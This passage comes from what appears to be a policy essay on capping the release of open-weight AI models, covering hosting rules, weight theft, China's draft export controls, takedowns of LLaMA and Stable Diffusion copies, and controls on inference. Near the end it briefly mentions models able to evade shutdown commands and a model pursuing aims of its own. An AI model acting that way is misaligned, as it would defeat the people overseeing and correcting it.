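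### Platforms, cloud providers and thieves

A hosting platform could refuse large uploads that lack a certificate showing that the model passed its tests. Uploads the size of Kimi K3, which is 1.4 terabytes, are easy to notice. Modified models are harder to handle because there are so many. The Manhattan Institute reports that the Qwen family alone has 151,448 derivative models on Hugging Face. No regulator could test each one, but a platform could require a certificate only for descendants of models close to the release limit. It could often recognise these descendants automatically, since light fine-tuning leaves most weights almost unchanged.

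Developers could still publish through a smaller platform, a platform in another country or a file-sharing network. A platform rule therefore mainly restricts companies and researchers who want to obey the law. It is still useful, because they produce most of the good modifications and depend on a convenient place to share them.

Cloud providers have more influence than the platforms do on ordinary use. Most businesses that use a large open model pay a company to host it. A government could forbid its cloud companies to host models above the limit, and those models would then lose most of their customers. It would be much harder to stop somebody from renting chips and loading the same weights privately. The provider could look for known files, but even a slight change to the weights produces a different file, and many customers encrypt their data.

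A release limit also makes theft more attractive. If nobody may publish a model with a score between 150 and 160, outsiders can get its weights only by stealing them, and one successful theft could have the same effect as publishing them. Copying 1.4 terabytes over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes about three hours.

Developers can make copying the weights much slower by limiting outgoing bandwidth, because a model's answers take up very little space. The cluster of 16 H200s considered earlier could generate about 16,000 tokens a second, which is half a megabit per second of text. If the operator limited the cluster's outgoing connection to 1 Mbit/s, copying the weights through it would take 130 days. Large companies run many clusters, so a thief could copy a different part from each one, and an employee could carry the weights out on a hard drive. Limiting bandwidth is still one of the cheapest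 protections, and a regulator could require it of every developer with a model above the release limit.

### China's position

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a release limit depends heavily on Beijing. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next point was about risk awareness, security and control. Some observers took Xi's call as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster thinks Chinese leaders, who have long insisted on both development and security, have not yet decided how to balance the two for open models. The Wire China (2026) likewise suggests that open weights have suited Beijing so far but that limits may now be necessary.

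On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that one aim is to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the details. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests:

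| Test in the Chinese draft | Models it covers |
|---|---|
| At least $10^{26}$ FLOP of training | None from China so far; the largest took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| Among the world's top ten in certain abilities when exported | Unclear, because rankings differ |

The right-hand column draws on ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which notes that developers could avoid the rule by staying just below 2 trillion parameters. No Z.ai model had crossed that threshold by October, so the parameter test would miss GLM-5.3, even though it is strong at hacking. The top-ten test might catch it, but that test also counts factors such as how widely a model is used, which has little to do with how dangerous it is.

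The draft's treatment of publication is a bigger problem for a cap. Technology that has already entered the public domain, for instance through an open-source release, is exempt, and exports involving open-source technology may also qualify for automatic approval. But running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. These rules make sense if the aim is to keep commercial secrets from foreign companies. A cap should instead treat publication more strictly than foreign hosting, because a model that anybody can download is far harder to supervise than one on a single foreign customer's servers. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive for companies to publish large models quickly, before the rule becomes final.

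The package's registration requirement could help enforce a cap. Since October 16, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, includes licensing model weights to foreign users among the exports that must be registered. It is less clear whether open publication counts, although the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open publication. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and for licensing abroad.

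If companies have to register open releases, the Chinese government will learn of them while it can still intervene. For now, registration gives the government information and is separate from the proposed licences. Comments on the draft closed on November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal on December 3.

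Chinese laboratories have also become more cautious on their own. DeepSeek has new release levels, and Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Only Alibaba's decision would do much for a cap on general ability. That decision may also have had commercial reasons, since the company had kept an earlier flagship closed in 2025, well before the draft.

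### Why one country's restriction isn't enough

Outsiders will start from the best weights they can find, wherever those come from. If nine countries enforce a release limit of 150 and a tenth lets its developers publish at 158, the effective limit is 158 everywhere. The nine countries could ban the model within their borders, but their residents could still download it.

In the summer of 2026, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 in July. The American order concerned access to closed models, so it didn't test a release limit, but it didn't slow publication in China. Another Just Security essay predicts that export controls on open models would be porous for the same reason, and argues for choosing a form of release according to each model's risk. Risk is a better basis for a rule, but such a rule would have the same weakness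 if only one country adopted it.

A country that restricts publication on its own can also lose influence. Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American ones for 36.5%, according to Hugging Face figures cited by the Manhattan Institute. If American developers stopped publishing, many of their users would probably switch to Chinese models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies give weights away to sell related products and services and make customers dependent. A country that kept publishing while others stopped would gain more of this business, so each government has a reason to wait for the others to restrict publication first.

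One country's restraint still helps if its developers are in the lead. The best closed models are American, and open models trail them by months partly because the American companies keep their weights private. If one of these companies published the weights of its best model, the lag would disappear immediately. An essay in Lawfare also rejects the common assumption that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't. But under a cap, this restraint would help only until developers in other countries caught up, which would take six to nine months on the earlier estimate.

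An effective release limit therefore has to include at least the United States and China, and soon afterwards every other country whose developers can build near-ceiling models. France would be an early candidate, since its leading developer, Mistral, is strongly committed to open weights. Hedlin thinks the United States and China would agree more easily if both had advanced open models, because each would be giving up something comparable. Otherwise, China might see an American proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry. This is a reasonable point, but a race to publish stronger models before the talks would use up some of the margin the talks were meant to protect.

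The countries would have to agree on one test and one limit, since a model that fails in one country could otherwise be released in another. A breach of this agreement would be easier to detect than a breach of a limit on training, because publication is visible and everybody would know within hours if a member's developer broke the rule. By then it would be too late to keep the weights private, so the members would also need advance notice of each release and enough time to object. Since the worst-case test described earlier includes two weeks of training, a notice period of two months would leave some time for a second team to repeat it and for governments to debate the result.

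## Responding when a published model turns out to be too capable

Once thousands of people have downloaded a published model, its developer cannot withdraw every copy, even if testers then find that the model exceeds the cap, either as published or after modification. Governments can still take six steps, but these affect careless users, law-abiding companies and determined states very differently.

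| Step | Careless user | Company | Determined state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | May hear about it and stop | Can no longer plead ignorance | Learns which files to collect |
| Stop hosting and commercial service | Loses the easy ways to get and use the model | Switches to a permitted model | Keeps its own copy |
| Trace large users | Too small to find | Deletes its copies and accepts checks | Refuses or hides its copies |
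| Restrict further training | Small runs go unnoticed | Cancels its projects | Trains on undeclared chips |
| Limit the hardware able to run it | Can't run a very large model | Can't run it on monitored chips | Loses little if it has its own chips |
| Strengthen defences | Causes less damage by accident | Recovers faster from attacks | Finds some attacks harder |

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) puts preparation first in its plan for responding to incidents with frontier models. For a published model, preparation would mean knowing the main hosts in advance, keeping a way to recognise its files, and having the legal power to act within hours.

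### Confirming the finding

A false alarm would deprive hospitals and businesses of a useful model, so a second team should repeat the test. The response also depends on how the model exceeded the cap. If it did so without modification, every copy is over the cap. If one team needed a long and expensive training run and kept the result private, a government may be able to seize that team's weights and leave the original in use for the time being. But if merging the original with another model or fine-tuning it for a weekend was enough, the government has to treat the original as over the cap too, because anyone can repeat the modification.

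Investigators should publish the result of the test without the method of modification. But people can still learn from the announcement which files are worth saving. When the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on image models that imitate real people, its users organised to archive them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, under generic names such as "Test model". Hosts should therefore freeze downloads before anyone announces the finding, while the second team is still checking it. If the finding is wrong, the freeze will have delayed downloads by only a few weeks.

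The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, contains an emergency power that could help. The head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of banned research. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved them. This power doesn't cover hosting, so a freeze on downloads would need a separate rule.

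### What takedowns achieved against LLaMA

According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers on February 24, 2023, and a week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face as well.

In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project for downloading the model. Meta's agent had reviewed some of the copies that other users had made of the project and believed that most or all of them infringed Meta's rights too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. These were copies of the project, so their number doesn't show how many people had the weights. Nobody knows how many copies of the model remained, but CyberScoop reported the same month that it was easily available through torrents, which let users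 send files directly to one another without a central host.

Takedowns under copyright law also have legal limits. If a user disputes one, GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. Meta could claim infringement because it had given LLaMA only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Most open-weight developers allow anyone to redistribute their models, so they couldn't make that claim. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) considers licences that a developer could later change or revoke, with platforms helping to enforce them. A law requiring hosts to remove any model above the cap would be more reliable, because enforcement wouldn't depend on whether the developer is willing to revoke a licence.

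### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its withdrawal

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image model, is a better test of what happens when a company withdraws a model it had deliberately published. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported many hundreds of known child abuse images in a dataset used to train the Stable Diffusion series. The company Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

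Copies stayed on the same platform. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file identical to Runway's original and describes it as an archive copy. Another copy, from the user ckpt, showed 9,410 downloads in a month. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described the model as still circulating widely. As with LLaMA, there is no count of private copies.

A government could achieve more than this case shows, because Runway only removed its own page. Hugging Face could have found the identical file by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A hash search would have missed the version that Comfy-Org also offers in a different number format, because the conversion changed the hash. To recognise that version, a host would need to compare the weights themselves.

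Copies also spread through people who specialise in making models easier to run. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 Hugging Face repositories for models modified to remove refusals, and 8,164 more for compressed versions of these models. Three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed versions. One of them, which had produced 936, later disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its files remained elsewhere. A government would therefore achieve more by stopping a few large redistributors than by pursuing the people who remove refusals one by one. The exact counts are uncertain because 10a Labs had GPT-5 classify the repositories and did not check its accuracy against human judgements.

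The same study suggests that convenience matters a great deal. Of 1,643 applications built on these models, 43% mentioned Ollama, a service that lets users install a model with one command, while only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Removing a model from such services would probably stop many people with no strong reason to want that particular model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that removal is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users but not for motivated ones.

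A very large model should be somewhat easier to withdraw than these were, because fewer hobbyists would store and share it. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than ten times as much as the biggest LLaMA model, which takes up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Companies and states could still easily store and share a file of that size.

### Tracing users and restricting further training

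Governments can order commercial hosts to stop running the model and to hand over records of who used it most. Platforms may also have records of downloads. Together, these records should identify most of the companies that depend on the model, but not people who got it from a torrent or a colleague's hard drive.

Cloud providers could also check what their customers plan to do with rented chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that such checks are harder for inference than for training. A training customer usually commits to a long job that is easy to identify, whereas a service running a model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. Cloud providers could start with customers who rent enough chips to run the model privately.

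The next step is to keep anyone from raising the model further above the cap. The technical body could use the emergency power to lower the reporting threshold from $10^{22}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP. A fine-tuning project like the earlier DeepSeek V3 example, at $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, would then need approval. The lower threshold would bind companies and customers of monitored data centres, but someone could still do the same training in about three days on 16 private chips.

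Regulators also need to restrict what people do with the model's answers, because a model above the cap can now be used to train others. The cluster of 16 H200s considered earlier could generate 10 billion tokens in about a week, as many as the large distillation dataset from 2025 contains. Its owner could then delete the weights and keep the dataset, which others could use to improve a smaller model. A search for copies of the original weights would find neither the dataset nor the new model.

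### When running the model is the danger

Limits on training are not enough if running the model could cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would then have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures. They think the same applies to a model that can automate much of AI research. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to stop before anyone trains such a model.

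*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) illustrates how much harder this would be. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would also have to find and monitor small clusters. If people compressed Kimi K3 to fit on five H200s, for example, the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below five.

Inspectors would also have to learn more about what each cluster is doing. Barnett describes two approaches. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as AI research or the development of biological weapons, which probably means reading users' prompts and the model's answers. Or they could verify that chips run only approved models. This would intrude less on privacy, but it would also block harmless models that nobody had submitted for approval, such as a student's experiment.

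Restricting chips to approved models works best if nearly all chips have suitable controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that controls on a substantial fraction of chips could still increase confidence that nobody was running an unapproved model. But a determined group would use chips without controls. If states don't trust one another's monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would also stop permitted AI from running on those chips.

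Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Fifteen use technology that commercial providers already have in production, so controls on ordinary companies could start fairly soon. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The ratings concern commercial providers and don't cover people running models on their own machines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how governments could shut down dangerous AI if consumer hardware were enough to run it.

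Governments might also misuse these powers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that they could use controls on hardware to monitor legitimate research, suppress commercial competitors or deny computing power to political opponents. This objection is more serious for controls on inference than for limits on training, because controls on inference affect far more people. An emergency measure should at least expire automatically, as the changes in the MIRI draft do. But copies of the model would still exist after 30 days, so there would be strong pressure to renew the measure.

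### What supervised destruction could mean

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a federal agency to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". If a model exists only on one company's servers, officials could watch staff erase the weights and backups. Even then, Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove to other states that no copy survived.

The agency could make American hosts and companies delete their copies of a published model, but it would have no direct power over copies abroad. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence, so deleting copies abroad would depend on other governments. Offline copies would be hard to find even within the United States, because a hard drive in a drawer uses no power and sends no data. Inspectors would need a search warrant and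 a reason to look there.

The summary of the bill bans developing and deploying superintelligence but doesn't mention possessing it. Someone who only keeps a copy arguably does neither. The full text could require holders to delete their copies and make it a crime to keep one knowingly. That would deter companies and most individuals, but it could criminalize people who had forgotten about an old download unless the law gave them time to comply.

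Because the bill also covers systems that others can easily modify into superintelligence, the agency might have to destroy a published model and many models derived from it once a single modified version reached superintelligence. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade shutdown commands. If the weights were already published, this would only produce a safer new version, and the old one would remain available.

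In practice, destroying a published model would have to mean deleting the copies officials can find and making the others hard to use. A statute should state this, because no one could keep or verify a promise to destroy every copy.

### Whether the response has to reach every copy

A common argument is that copies that remain after a model is withdrawn pose little risk, because a large model is of little use without expensive hardware, it soon becomes outdated, and defenders have better systems. This is partly true, since reducing the number of usable copies reduces the risk even if some survive.

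Suppose 10,000 groups hold a dangerous model, and each independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. A catastrophe is then practically certain. If 99% of the groups delete the model, 100 remain and the chance falls to 63%. If 99.9% delete it, ten remain and the chance is under 10%. But the groups that keep it are likely to be the most determined. If each of the last ten has a 10% chance, like the ten strong laboratories in the earlier example, the overall risk is back up to 65%.

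Better defences can reduce the damage that the remaining groups do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or how widely they have spread. Software companies could repair flaws faster, laboratories could screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and power companies could prepare to work without their computer networks. Özcan and colleagues want such preparations to reinforce the regulation of advanced AI rather than replace it.

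Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defenders might eventually win, as in computer security, attackers may have time to strike before everyone has repaired their systems.

A cap makes it harder to defend against published models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that the biggest investors in computing power keep producing the strongest models and may be able to use them against risks from weaker models that have spread, depending partly on the size of their lead. Under a cap, these developers have no lead over a published model at the cap, which never becomes outdated, and they are behind one that exceeds it.

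Defenders would still have more chips. A government with 16,000 H200s could run a thousand times as many copies as a group with 16. That would help with tasks such as finding software flaws, where the results of many attempts are easy to check. It would help less with developing a vaccine, which also needs laboratories, trials and factories.

A government could let selected defenders use a system above the cap, perhaps the published model itself. This would offset some of the advantage human attackers had gained, but it would require another exemption from the cap and create another system that had to be protected from theft. Defenders would also be relying on a model that nobody knows how to align. If the danger came from the model pursuing aims of its own, a defender's copy might pursue the same ones.
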